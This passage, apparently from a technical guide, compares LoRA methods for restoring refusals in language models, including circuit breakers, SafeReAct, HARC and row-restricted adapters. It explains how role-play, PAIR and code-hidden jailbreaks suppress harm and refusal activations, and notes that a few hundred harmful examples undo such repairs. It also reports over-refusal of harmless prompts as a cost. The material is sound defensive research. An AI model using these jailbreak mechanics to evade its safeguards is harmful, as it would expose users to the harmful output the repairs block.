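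Suppose refusal needs one direction and the adapter has rank 8, leaving a surplus of 7. If the base task has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the limit is 7/118.5, or about 6% of C. If the intrinsic dimension is 15.5, the limit rises to about 45% of C. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used both values in simulations. A wide range of ranks kept both losses at or below 0.05 when the dimension was 118.5, but only a narrow range did at 15.5, and no rank did at 1.2.

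Too low a rank causes a different problem, because the adapter can't learn the new task:

fine-tuning loss ≥ C × (1 − r / intdim(Θ_ft))

For example, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 90% of the loss on a task with an intrinsic dimension of 10.

The limit on base-task damage depends on three assumptions:

1. The two signal subspaces are perpendicular.
2. Each task has some noise, but much less than the other task's signal.
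3. The largest singular value of Θ_base, divided by the smallest nonzero one of Θ_ft, is less than the refusal task's signal-to-noise ratio, s_ft/σ_ft. The adapter then learns all of the refusal task before it starts erasing the base task.

The theorem also describes only the end of training. In the same model, full fine-tuning learns refusal at a rate proportional to the squared signal, s_ft², and erases the base task at a rate proportional to the squared noise, σ_ft². If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, learning is 100 times as fast as forgetting. Stopping full fine-tuning early would then protect reasoning without LoRA, so the mathematics doesn't prove that a low-rank update is necessary.

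Applying the result to a transformer requires a further assumption. Training rank-1 adapters on three MLP modules in each of 48 layers makes 144 separate rank-1 changes, so its success doesn't show that refusal needs only one direction. The claim that reasoning has a high intrinsic dimension is also an intuition, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman support with one further experiment.

### Jailbreaks and a failure on a smaller model

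In that experiment, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to refuse harmful requests, and measured its ability on three short language-understanding tests (COPA, MultiRC and CB). LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability. They argue that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so probably has a lower intrinsic dimension, which would make it more vulnerable to surplus rank.

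Instruction-tuned models in general don't behave this way. Mou and colleagues' LoRA refusal training barely lowered the MMLU and maths scores of two larger chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This would fit the theory if larger models' abilities have a higher intrinsic dimension, or if MMLU and maths draw on more directions than the three short tests. But nobody has measured either, and because the theory can so easily fit both results, they don't test it well.

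The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to intrinsic dimension. Mou and colleagues trained on jailbreak prompts with full safe answers, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on direct refusals. A small model might overlearn a repeated refusal and apply it to harmless questions, which would lower its scores on any test. Training the 1.5B and 7B versions of the same model on the same data and running the same tests on both would show whether size is the cause. Until someone does that, a LoRA repair on a model below 7 billion parameters needs especially careful capability tests.

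Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested plain harmful requests but not jailbreaks, which they consider out of scope because defending against them usually takes more than fine-tuning. Their rank and layer results may not carry over to jailbreaks, since recognising a harmful question hidden inside a story may take more capacity or different layers. They also measured only safety and reasoning, so a model trained with the configuration that looks best in their plots could still refuse too many harmless requests.

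### Chosen layers against random layers

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tests the choice of layers in two small models, BERT-base (a transformer with 110 million parameters) and Mamba-130m (which uses a different architecture). Billa measured which layers' activations changed most during fine-tuning, then placed LoRA adapters in those layers, in the same number of random layers, or in all layers. The rank was lower when more layers had adapters, which kept the number of trainable parameters equal. The table gives the final training loss, averaged over two runs.

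| Model and training objective | Layers that change most | Random layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, masked words | 2.440 | 2.305 | 2.257 |
| BERT-base, next sentence | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| BERT-base, SimCSE | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Mamba-130m, next word | 1.178 | 1.180 | 1.148 |
| Mamba-130m, SimCSE | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Mamba-130m, Barlow Twins | 96.55 | 97.73 | 94.39 |

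SimCSE and Barlow Twins train a model's internal representations of sentences. Adapters in all layers had the lowest loss, or tied for it, in every row. The chosen layers beat random ones on Mamba but lost two of three comparisons on BERT. Loss measures only how well a model learns the new task, but a safety repair also has to preserve the model's other abilities. These models are also far smaller than the ones people usually repair.

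Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, on scheduling problems, using rank-16 adapters on eight of its 36 layers. Over three runs, training the layers with the strongest activations gave an average accuracy of 39.8%, and training random layers gave 40.7%. Before training, the model scored 13.3% in Henry's main comparison. Henry concludes that placement didn't matter at this scale. However, the test had only three to five problems at each of six difficulty levels, so it could have missed a difference of several percentage points. It also didn't include a run with adapters on all layers.

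Outside safety, the strongest evidence for training the middle layers comes from *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided each of four OLMo2 models into five blocks of layers and put LoRA adapters in different blocks, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with adapters in a single middle block and 28% with adapters in all layers. The best middle placements also beat all layers on the 13B model (30% against 27%) and the 32B model (32% against 29%). Adapters in only the first block scored lower than adapters in all layers on the 13B model (22% against 27%), as did adapters in only the last block on the 1B model (13.5% against 19%).

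These results conflict with Billa's. The 32B model also scored lower than the 7B model, so at least some of the runs were probably far from the best their model could do. A middle placement may have scored best because it suited the training settings. The best block also varied between models, and picking the best of several placements after seeing the scores exaggerates its advantage. On ToxiGen, a test involving toxic text, the difference between regions was smaller. With OLMo2-13B divided into thirds, accuracy was 46.5% for the first, 47.2% for the middle and 45.5% for the last. With the model divided into tenths, accuracy was 47.7% for the fifth tenth and 38.2% for the last, so the evidence for avoiding the very last layers is stronger than the evidence for choosing any particular middle block.

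### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of training. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, studied placement at a much finer scale. They froze each adapter's A matrix and trained only 5,000 to 100,000 individual entries in the B matrices across the whole model, chosen at random or by gradient. One of their two gradient scores was the size of an entry's average gradient over a few dozen examples, so an entry scored highly if most examples pushed it in the same direction.

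For ordinary supervised fine-tuning, choosing adapter entries at random worked almost as well as choosing them by gradient score. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.7% on seven tests before instruction tuning. Afterward it averaged 69.1% with random entries, 69.6% and 69.7% with the two gradient scores, and 69.9% with the whole adapter. On a harder science test, the result was two points higher with one gradient score than with random entries, and ten points lower with the other.

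The choice of which adapter entries to train mattered far more in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to each problem and training reinforces the better ones. Training random entries raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 53.6% to 55.2%. Training entries selected by either gradient score raised it to at least 74.8%, which matched training the whole adapter. The effect was smaller on instruction-tuned models.

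Sehanobish and Lovering trace the difference to how gradients change between training steps. In Qwen2.5-7B, successive supervised gradients pointed in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Almost any set of weights could therefore build up a useful change. In reinforcement learning the similarity was about zero, so most weights moved back and forth and made little progress.

Refusal training is supervised, so an adapter placed at random will probably learn to refuse about as well as one placed deliberately. But the random entries in this study were spread over every layer, so they show that a thin adapter throughout the model can work, not that an adapter on any eight layers would. The study also didn't test DPO or measure refusals.

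### Choosing the modules

Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, propose a cheap way to choose modules, which needs only a forward pass through the model on some of the training data. For a module with weights W and input z, they calculate

score = ‖Wz‖ / ‖Wz̃‖

where z̃ is a random vector with the same length as z. A score well above 1 means that the module already responds strongly to this kind of data. A score near or below 1 means that it responds no more than it would to noise, so it has more to learn. PLoP averages the squared scores for each type of module and puts adapters on the types with the lowest averages. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, the query and key modules averaged about 2.6 on maths problems, while the output, value and down modules averaged 0.90, 0.97 and 1.05. PLoP would adapt those last three.

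Hayou and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems and tested it on GSM8K. With about 44 million trainable parameters, the model scored 75.4% when they adapted the modules PLoP chose and 75.0% when they adapted the three MLP modules. With 27.5 million, it scored 75.2% using PLoP's choice and 74.6% using the modules PLoP ranked worst. These small differences could easily be due to chance, since GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions. Adapting only the query, key and value modules gave 69.5%, a much clearer drop, but this also trained fewer parameters.

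Placement again mattered more in reinforcement learning, where training adapters on the modules PLoP chose gave a score of 74.5%, compared with 71.4% for the same number of parameters on the modules it ranked worst. Hayou and colleagues also tried using the score to choose layers, but the results were inconsistent, so PLoP chooses only module types.

None of this confirms that the up-projection is special. The up-projections contained 38% of the weights that Sehanobish and Lovering could choose from, but only 9% to 20% of the 10,000 entries with the highest average gradients. Their selection favoured the value module, and often the output module too. They studied maths instead of refusal, so both findings could be right. But the up-projection result so far comes from one model family and one type of training data.

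The best modules to adapt can also depend on the architecture. In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested two models with fewer than 1 billion parameters that combine attention with recurrent components, which process text as a running summary. In both models, adapting only the attention modules gave the best GSM8K score, higher than adapting every type of module. In one model, adapting attention or the MLP alone raised the score by about nine or ten points, but adapting both lowered it by 15. The ranking is uncertain because they mostly ran each setup once and used no more than 256 GSM8K questions.

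For an ordinary transformer, adapters on all seven modules are the safest starting point. MLP-only adapters are a reasonable alternative that trains fewer parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's results also support including the MLP.

### Why different measurements point to different depths

People often choose layers by measuring something inside the model, and the answer depends on what they measure:

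| Measurement | Where it was largest | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of individual adapter weights before training | Layers 0 to 4 | Sehanobish and Lovering |
| Change in attention weights during training | Last layers | Zhao, Gong and colleagues |
| Change in activations after training | Towards the output | Billa |
| Benefit from swapping in fine-tuned layers | Middle layers, by a tiny margin | Zhao, Gong and colleagues |
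| Trade-off after training safety adapters | Middle layers | Xue and Mirzasoleiman |

A gradient predicts only the effect of a very small change to the weights at one point in training. Training makes many larger changes, and the Adam optimiser divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a large gradient doesn't necessarily move further than others. How far it moves depends more on whether its gradients keep the same sign.

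Activations change most near the output partly because changes accumulate. An adapter in layer 3 alters the vector that every later layer receives, so activations in layer 30 can change a lot even if that layer is untrained. In Sehanobish and Lovering's reinforcement learning runs, between 70% and 98% of the entries they selected were in layers 0 to 4, but the model's predictions, decoded layer by layer, changed most in the late layers.

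Later layers may also receive larger updates because they are closer to the loss. Billa tested this by rescaling the updates after every step so that each layer changed by the same proportion of its size. Without rescaling, activations changed more in layers nearer the output in 189 of 190 runs. With equal updates, this pattern disappeared in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model but became stronger in GPT-2 when both were trained on ordinary text. It was also present in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Unequal updates therefore explain the pattern in only some models.

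Causal tests such as swapping, freezing and patching measure whether a layer's current contents affect the behaviour. Hase and colleagues showed in editing experiments that a layer that affects the behaviour is not necessarily the one where a change works best.

### Choosing the rank

Rank 8 is a sensible first choice for refusal training on 7B to 8B models, and it is the rank Mou and colleagues usually used. A 14B model may need rank 16. If rank 8 lowers capability and the training answers are direct refusals, rank 1 is worth trying.

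The choice depends partly on how varied the training data is. By Thinking Machines Lab's estimate, the adapter on 16 up-projections could store about 0.6 million bits. That should be plenty for refusals that mostly repeat the same few sentences, but 4,000 varied safe answers could contain 0.8 million bits, so the adapter might not be able to learn them fully.

A trial run can show whether the rank is too high or too low. After training at rank 8, an engineer can calculate the stable rank of each BA product. If most of the values are close to 1, a rank-1 adapter would probably do nearly as well. If many are close to 8, a higher rank may help. Stable rank can be low even when weaker directions matter, so it's best to train again at the new rank and compare the models.

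### Restricting layers in PEFT

Most people train LoRA adapters with PEFT, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face. Its `LoraConfig` object has separate settings for modules and layers. This example reproduces the placement that Xue and Mirzasoleiman found best on the 14B model:

```python
from peft import LoraConfig, get_peft_model

config = LoraConfig(
    r=1,
    lora_alpha=2,
    target_modules=["up_proj"],
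    layers_to_transform=list(range(16, 32)),
    layers_pattern="layers",
    task_type="CAUSAL_LM",
)
model = get_peft_model(model, config)
model.print_trainable_parameters()
```

`target_modules` lists the modules that receive adapters, and `layers_to_transform` lists the layers where they are added. `layers_pattern` is the name of the layer stack in the model's code (`layers` in Qwen and Llama models). The `lora_alpha` value is only an example.

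PEFT counts layers from 0, so `range(16, 32)` selects the 17th to the 32nd. Xue and Mirzasoleiman appear to count from 1, since that would make their layers 17 to 32 exactly the middle third of a 48-layer model. Anyone copying layer numbers from a paper should check which convention it uses.

PEFT's layer setting, `layers_to_transform`, works only if `target_modules` is a list. PEFT treats a single string as a pattern to match against full module names, and the shortcut `"all-linear"` is also a string, so it can't be combined with the layer setting. To adapt every module in the selected layers, the list should contain `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj`, `o_proj`, `gate_proj`, `up_proj` and `down_proj`. The `rank_pattern` setting gives particular modules or layers a different rank.

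An unrecognised setting normally causes an error, but training on the wrong layers does not. Borobia and colleagues therefore checked that every intended module had an adapter and that no other module did. The last line of the example above should print 303,104 trainable parameters. Printing the names of all trainable weights should give 32 entries, an A and a B matrix for each of the 16 layers.

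### Comparing placements at equal parameter count

With adapters on all seven modules of Llama 3.1 8B, these placements have the same number of trainable parameters, so an engineer can compare them fairly on the actual repair:

| Placement | Layers | Rank | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 32 | 8 | 20,971,520 |
| Chosen layers | 8 | 32 | 20,971,520 |
| Random layers | 8 | 32 | 20,971,520 |

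If the chosen layers are consecutive, the layers in each random set should be too. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of depth with the effect of spreading the adapters out. The chosen and random placements have the same rank, so any difference in their results depends only on which layers are trained. The all-layers adapter has a lower rank, and one extra run with the chosen layers at rank 8 would help show whether that matters.

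Every run should use the same data. The best learning rate may differ between placements, so each placement should get the same small learning-rate search. Hayou and colleagues tried five learning rates for each placement in their supervised maths runs. Saving several checkpoints during training also helps, because placements can then be compared at the same harmful rate. At that rate, over-refusal and capability retention show which repair did less damage.

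Ten random sets and three repeats of each of the other two placements make 16 runs. As calculated earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 18 minutes for one pass through 4,000 examples, so 16 runs of one pass each would take about five hours in total, not counting the learning-rate search.

If an adapter on the chosen layers does no better than one on random layers, the localisation hasn't helped, and training all layers is simpler. If it does better, the chosen layers probably have some special role in the behaviour. There is little reason to restrict the repair to them, though, unless the adapter also beats one trained on all layers, or matches it and the shorter backward pass saves enough time to matter.

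## Choosing the training data and the objective

Refusal training and DPO both work on the text a model produces, so they need written answers. Developers usually take these from another model or a public dataset instead of writing thousands by hand, so the adapter learns the source's wording, length and layout along with the refusal.

### Answers in another model's style

When the model assigns probability p to a token in the training answer, the loss for that token is −log p, and the training step pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If a typical token has a probability of 0.9 in an answer that matches the model's own style and 0.5 in an unfamiliar style, the push is five times as strong in the unfamiliar style. Only a few tokens decide whether an answer is a refusal, so most of the training on an unfamiliar answer goes into imitating its style. Those changes can also affect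 the model's behavior on ordinary tasks.

SafeChain is a public dataset of about 50,000 safe answers to harmful prompts, each with a long chain of reasoning, all written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on it for four reasoning models, mixing in extra reasoning data to protect ability. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths test, fell by 13 to 25 percentage points. They suggest that the answers were too unlike what the models would have written. But all four models had learned to reason from R1's output, so its answers should have been fairly similar to what they would have written. The training also took more than ten times as long as the methods it was compared with, which alone might explain the loss.

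Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *HARC*. They trained adapters on an equal mix of refusals, apparently written by Llama 3, and harmless conversations from the public dataset UltraChat. When the models learned to imitate both kinds of answer, Qwen2.5-7B's score for following precise instructions, such as a word limit, fell from 53.6% to 33.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 52.1% to 45.7%. In another run, the models still learned to imitate the refusals, but imitation of the UltraChat answers was replaced with a penalty that kept the models' predictions on those conversations close to what they had been before training. Qwen then scored 51.2% and Llama 50.0%, so most of the damage seems to have come from imitating the harmless answers.

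Mixing in ordinary conversation didn't prevent over-refusal. Although half of every batch was harmless, the share of XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts that Qwen refused rose from 9.1% to 33.9% in the imitation run.

### Loss layers and adapter layers

A representation loss avoids some of these problems because it sets a target for the model's internal activations. Some versions need only prompts. The engineer has to choose separately which layers' activations enter the loss (the loss layers) and which layers carry adapters.

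An adapter can affect activations only in its own layer and later layers. If the loss is computed on activations at layer 20, adapters in layers 0 to 20 receive a gradient. Unless another term in the loss depends on the model's output, an adapter in layer 25 receives none, and its B matrix stays at its initial value of zero. If a paper reports "training layers 10 and 20", the training may therefore have changed weights in all 21 layers from 0 to 20.

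The choice also affects how much compute training takes. In a 32-layer model, if the loss uses no layer above layer 20 and has no output term, each forward pass can stop at layer 20 and skip the top third of the model.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers as an alternative to refusal training. A jailbreak may get past a refusal, but the model still has to form the activations that produce a harmful answer. Circuit breakers change those activations so that the model can't continue.

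Let h(x) be the activations for a text x with the adapter switched off, and h′(x) the activations with it on. For harmful text x_s and ordinary text x_r, the two losses are

L_break = max(0, cos(h(x_s), h′(x_s)))

L_retain = ‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖

The cosine starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. Pushing it below 0 earns nothing more. At step t of T, training minimises

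α(1 − t/2T) L_break + α(t/2T) L_retain

All the weight is on L_break at first, and by the last step the two losses count equally.

The loss is computed at layers 10 and 20, and the adapters are on every linear module in layers 0 to 20. The retain loss is stricter than it looks because the layers above 20 are frozen. If the activations at layer 20 match the original ones at every token, the model's output must also match.

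When a model that refuses well is given a harmful request, it won't form the activations of a harmful answer, so training has none to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. For Llama 3 8B, they also added refusals to the ordinary text so that training wouldn't erase the model's existing refusals.

The rate of harmful responses, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. The MT-Bench conversation scores barely changed. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. When the breaker works, the model often produces nonsense instead of a polite refusal, which may be unacceptable in a product.

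Some later attempts to reproduce the method used more training than the original 150 steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports using 500 steps with rank-16 adapters in the same layers. Chua and colleagues got good results on Llama 3.1 8B with 150 steps. On Qwen2.5-7B, they used 500 steps, batches four times as large and two different pairs of loss layers, but the average attack score fell only from 63.2 to 50.9 out of 100.

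Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged, trained a small classifier on its activations, and stopped any answer the classifier flagged. At a similar rate of wrongful refusals, the rate of harmful answers averaged 14.3% over five tests on Mistral, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. This was an easy test because the attackers didn't know about the classifier. Still, a classifier is worth considering before training an adapter if you control how the model is served.

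### SafeReAct and the masking hypothesis

Li and colleagues developed SafeReAct, a method that uses a representation loss to repair models that have lost safe behaviour through later training. They hypothesise that reasoning training masks the model's refusal behaviour without erasing it. If so, the target activations can come from the model itself.

The first attempt to restore refusals used only prompts, on the R1-distilled versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut the rate of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, from 29% to 1% for both models. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 33% to 17% for the Llama model and from 45% to 23% for the Qwen model. The models could clearly still refuse. But the added examples also lowered each model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math problems, by 11 points,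 so a permanent safety prompt would make the models considerably worse at math.

The result also suggests an easy way to get training data, though Li and colleagues didn't try it. A developer could collect the model's own safe answers with the examples in the prompt, then train an adapter to give those answers without the examples.

They next removed the weights most involved in reasoning. Each weight's importance for a set of texts is

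score = |W| × ‖X‖₂

where W is the weight and ‖X‖₂ measures how strongly its input is active over those texts. They took the top 40% of weights for reasoning problems, left out any that were also in the top 30% for safe answers, and set the rest to zero. This removes between 10% and 40% of the weights, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Both models became clearly safer, while removing a random 20% of the weights made little difference.

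Masking would explain this, but a simpler explanation is that a model may give vaguer answers after losing much of its reasoning, and a judge may rate these as safe. The random control doesn't rule this out because it didn't target an ability. Removing the weights for an unrelated skill would be a better control. Li and colleagues also chose the 40% and 30% thresholds based on JailbreakBench results and built the safe answers from AdvBench, so neither test is independent of the method.

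Masking is more plausible because Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models that had lost refusals through harmless fine-tuning.

#### Training towards the pruned copy

SafeReAct uses the pruned model as a teacher. For harmful prompts x and loss layers I, the alignment loss is

L_align = Σ_{i∈I} ‖h′_i(x) − h_i^pruned(x + s)‖

Here s is a sentence added to the pruned model's prompt to remind it not to generate harmful or misleading content. The model being trained doesn't see this sentence, so it has to learn the safer activations without it. The formula doesn't specify which tokens the loss compares. In a transformer of this kind, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the reminder matters only if the loss compares tokens that come after it.

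The retention loss keeps the activations on about 1,000 long reasoning examples close to the original ones. The weights on the two losses follow the same schedule as in circuit breakers, shifting from alignment towards retention until they are equal. Training takes 300 steps with batches of 16, rank-16 adapters and a learning rate of 0.00002.

For the 8B model, the loss layers are 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The paper describes adapters on "a few layers" but doesn't list these separately from the loss layers. The adapters could be in those six layers only, or in every layer up to 30. With adapters on all seven modules, the first option has 7.9 million trainable parameters and the second has 40.6 million. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the released code. Because the paper leaves this unclear, its results can't serve as evidence for adapting only a few layers.

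The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, then GSM8K accuracy. OpenThinker-7B is a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Before | Circuit breakers | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33 / 88 | 2 / 85 | 27 / 63 | 0 / 87 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45 / 92 | 47 / 92 | 8 / 71 | 1 / 91 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 / 93 | 41 / 85 | 9 / 79 | 0 / 91 |
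| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23 / 94 | 17 / 86 | 7 / 81 | 0 / 94 |

SafeReAct was the safest method on every model and lost at most two points on GSM8K. Circuit breakers again did poorly on the Qwen models. Li and colleagues think this is because those models answer in a style unlike that of the harmful text in the circuit-breaker data. The same data may not produce the activations that the method has to break.

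SafeReAct also worked on models trained for other subjects. On a medical version of Llama 3 8B, the harmful rate fell from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on the medical exam MedQA fell from 77% to 74%. The harmful rate fell from 47% to 3% on a finance model, from 23% to 2% on one 32B reasoning model, and from 27% to 3% on another. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by no more than two points on the four models tested, though the test only searched for standard refusal phrases.

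These effects are large enough to be convincing, but the near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the method works. The pruned teacher was chosen for its safety on the same benchmark, each result comes from one run, and Li and colleagues report no test against jailbreak attacks. The small loss of ability also depends on the setting α. The 7B model lost one point on GSM8K at the default of 10, but four to six points at 2, 5 and 20, so a developer should choose α on separate test questions. It is also unclear whether the pruning is necessary. A run with the unpruned model as the teacher, given only the reminder, would show how much pruning adds.

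### HARC and jailbreaks

Jailbreaks need a different target, because the model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly and comply only when it is disguised. Chua and colleagues looked for two directions in the activations, one for recognising harm and one for refusing. Each is the average activation for one group of prompts minus the average for another, scaled to length 1. They took the harm direction at the last token of the request and the refusal direction at the template token just after it.

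Attacks suppressed the harm and refusal directions in different ways. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to play an unrestricted character suppressed the refusal direction but left the harm direction active. PAIR, which rewrites a request until it works, suppressed the harm direction. Hiding the request in a programming task suppressed both. Under the first two attacks, the harm direction became strongly active again once the model began to answer, but too late to stop the answer.

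HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) trains the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the activations and the two directions, the loss is

L = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

For harmless prompts the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which discourages both. Similar losses apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, with directions measured there. Training also includes the refusals and the penalty on changed predictions from the runs above. Despite the name, no term links the two directions. The loss rewards each separately, in the hope that they will also appear together on new attacks.

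#### How HARC picks its loss layers

Every layer has a score made of four factors:

score = (1 − |cos(harm, refusal)|) × (1 − |cos(harm_a, refusal_a)|) × |cos(harm, harm_a)| × |cos(refusal, refusal_a)|

The subscript a marks directions measured in the answer. The score is high for layers where the harm and refusal directions differ from each other but each is similar in the prompt and the answer. Training starts with the two highest-scoring layers, and the number of layers rises to four over the first 1,000 of 4,000 steps.

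The method selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, these are the last four layers it allows, since it excludes those nearest each end. Always choosing the last four allowed layers would have given the same result. Chua and colleagues don't compare other loss layers, so their results provide little evidence about whether the score is useful.

HARC measures activations only at selected layers, but its adapters aren't confined to them. The adapters have rank 32 and cover all seven modules, and the reported count of 84 million trainable parameters matches adapters in all 32 layers of Llama.

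The comparison with plain LoRA uses the same adapters and data. The table shows results as parts of the objective are added one at a time. Attack scores are averages over three attacks, rescaled from a judge's 1-to-5 rating to 0–100. A score of 25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was rated 2.

| Training | Llama: attack score | Llama: XSTest refusals | Qwen: attack score | Qwen: XSTest refusals |
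|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 10.9% | 63.1 | 9.1% |
| Plain LoRA, imitating all answers | 18.0 | 23.9% | 31.2 | 33.9% |
| Refusals and prediction penalty | 23.3 | 6.5% | 40.0 | 9.6% |
| Adding the prompt loss | 12.0 | 3.9% | 14.7 | 5.7% |
| Adding both activation losses (HARC) | 12.0 | 3.5% | 17.3 | 2.6% |

The prediction penalty accounts for most of the improvement in over-refusal but makes the models somewhat less safe. The activation losses then roughly halve the attack score on Llama and more than halve it on Qwen. The loss on the answer adds little benefit beyond the loss on the prompt, and Qwen was slightly safer without it. Average ability stayed within half a point of the original on both models.

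Requests hidden in code remained a problem, with attack scores falling only from 35 to 29 on Llama and from 41.7 to 34 on Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts barely activate either direction, so the loss has little to strengthen. Someone with access to the weights could also easily undo the repair, using about 160 harmful training examples, compared with about 400 to undo circuit breakers.

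### Safety Circuit Alignment

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, kept the ordinary objectives and restricted the weights instead. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, chooses individual rows of the MLP matrices, each of which computes one output number. The update to a matrix W is

W′ = W + MBA

where BA is the usual LoRA product and M is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. A zero in M cancels the update to that row. The chosen rows are spread over many layers, so this is a finer kind of selection than choosing layers.

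To find the rows, they froze the model and trained the mask on 100 harmful prompts. The model had to refuse when all MLP rows except the chosen ones were switched off, and give harmful answers when only the chosen rows were switched off. A penalty kept the chosen set small. In Llama 3 8B, the set contained 10,376 rows, about 1% of the total.

All of these models except Mistral were pretrained models with no chat training. The Llama model already refused 48% of one set of harmful prompts, and the Qwen model refused 35%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, switching off the chosen rows raised Llama's harmful rate from 48% to 91% and Qwen's from 33% to 89%. This supports the masking hypothesis, since reasoning models made directly from pretrained ones could have some refusal to mask.

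But other rows would also work. Repeated searches of the same model found sets of rows that overlapped by only 26%, and each set could produce refusals by itself, so a search for a safety circuit is likely to find one of several.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with unrestricted LoRA and with the same number of randomly chosen rows. Each cell gives the harmful rate on HarmBench, then the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

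| Model and objective | Before | Unrestricted LoRA | Random rows | Chosen rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 50.3 / 0.8 | 17.0 / 18.8 | 18.9 / 2.8 | 5.7 / 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal training | 34.0 / 5.2 | 0.6 / 28.4 | 20.8 / 5.6 | 6.9 / 6.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, refusal training | 39.6 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 7.6 | 9.4 / 5.2 | 2.5 / 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 50.3 / 0.8 | 17.0 / 2.8 | 6.9 / 3.6 | 0.6 / 3.2 |
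| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 34.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 34.8 | 0.0 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 17.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, DPO | 39.6 / 0.8 | 16.4 / 4.8 | 37.7 / 2.0 | 7.6 / 5.6 |

With refusal training, unrestricted LoRA made Qwen and Mistral safer than LoRA restricted to the chosen rows did, but it made all three models refuse more harmless prompts. It also lowered their scores on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, by 2.6 to 4.6 points, while restricted LoRA lowered them by at most 1.4. With DPO, all three models scored higher on GSM8K with unrestricted LoRA.

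Some of the lower over-refusal came from refusing less in general. XSTest also has 200 harmful prompts that resemble its harmless ones. After refusal training on the chosen rows, Llama still gave harmful answers to 62.0% of these, compared with 64.5% before training and 50.5% with unrestricted LoRA.

The comparison with random rows is the strongest part of the study. Over four runs of refusal training, the average harmful rate on Llama was 5.5% for the chosen rows and 20.3% for random ones. The gaps on Qwen and Mistral were 8.5 and 7.2 percentage points. On Llama, the worst run with the chosen rows had a lower harmful rate (8.8%) than the best of 18 runs with random rows (11.3%). This is good evidence that selecting weights can help safety training, although the study tested the selection of rows, not layers.

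The advantage over unrestricted LoRA is less certain, because the unrestricted adapters also covered the attention modules and the chosen-row run on Llama used a larger batch. More importantly, Yu and colleagues describe no retention data for refusal training. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, a penalty on changed predictions greatly reduced over-refusal in adapters that covered the whole model. Nobody has tested whether choosing rows still helps with such a penalty.

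### Matching the objective to the failure

A quick way to narrow the choice is to add a safety reminder and a few example refusals to the prompt, then measure the rate of harmful responses again. If the rate falls sharply, the model can still refuse, so the adapter has less to learn.

| Failure | Data available | Objective to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals return with a safety prompt | Harmful prompts only | SafeReAct | Jailbreaks are untested |
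| Refusals don't return with a safety prompt | Harmful prompts and safe answers | Refusal training with a penalty on changed predictions | Over-refusal |
| The model refuses plain requests but not jailbreaks | Harmful prompts, refusals and harmless conversations | HARC | Requests hidden in code |
| The same, in a Llama or Mistral model | Harmful answers | Circuit breakers | Nonsense output |
| Unsafe answers to mixed or borderline requests | Pairs of safer and less safe answers | DPO with LoRA | Over-refusal |
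| Hidden trigger | No examples of the trigger | None of these | A false sense of safety |

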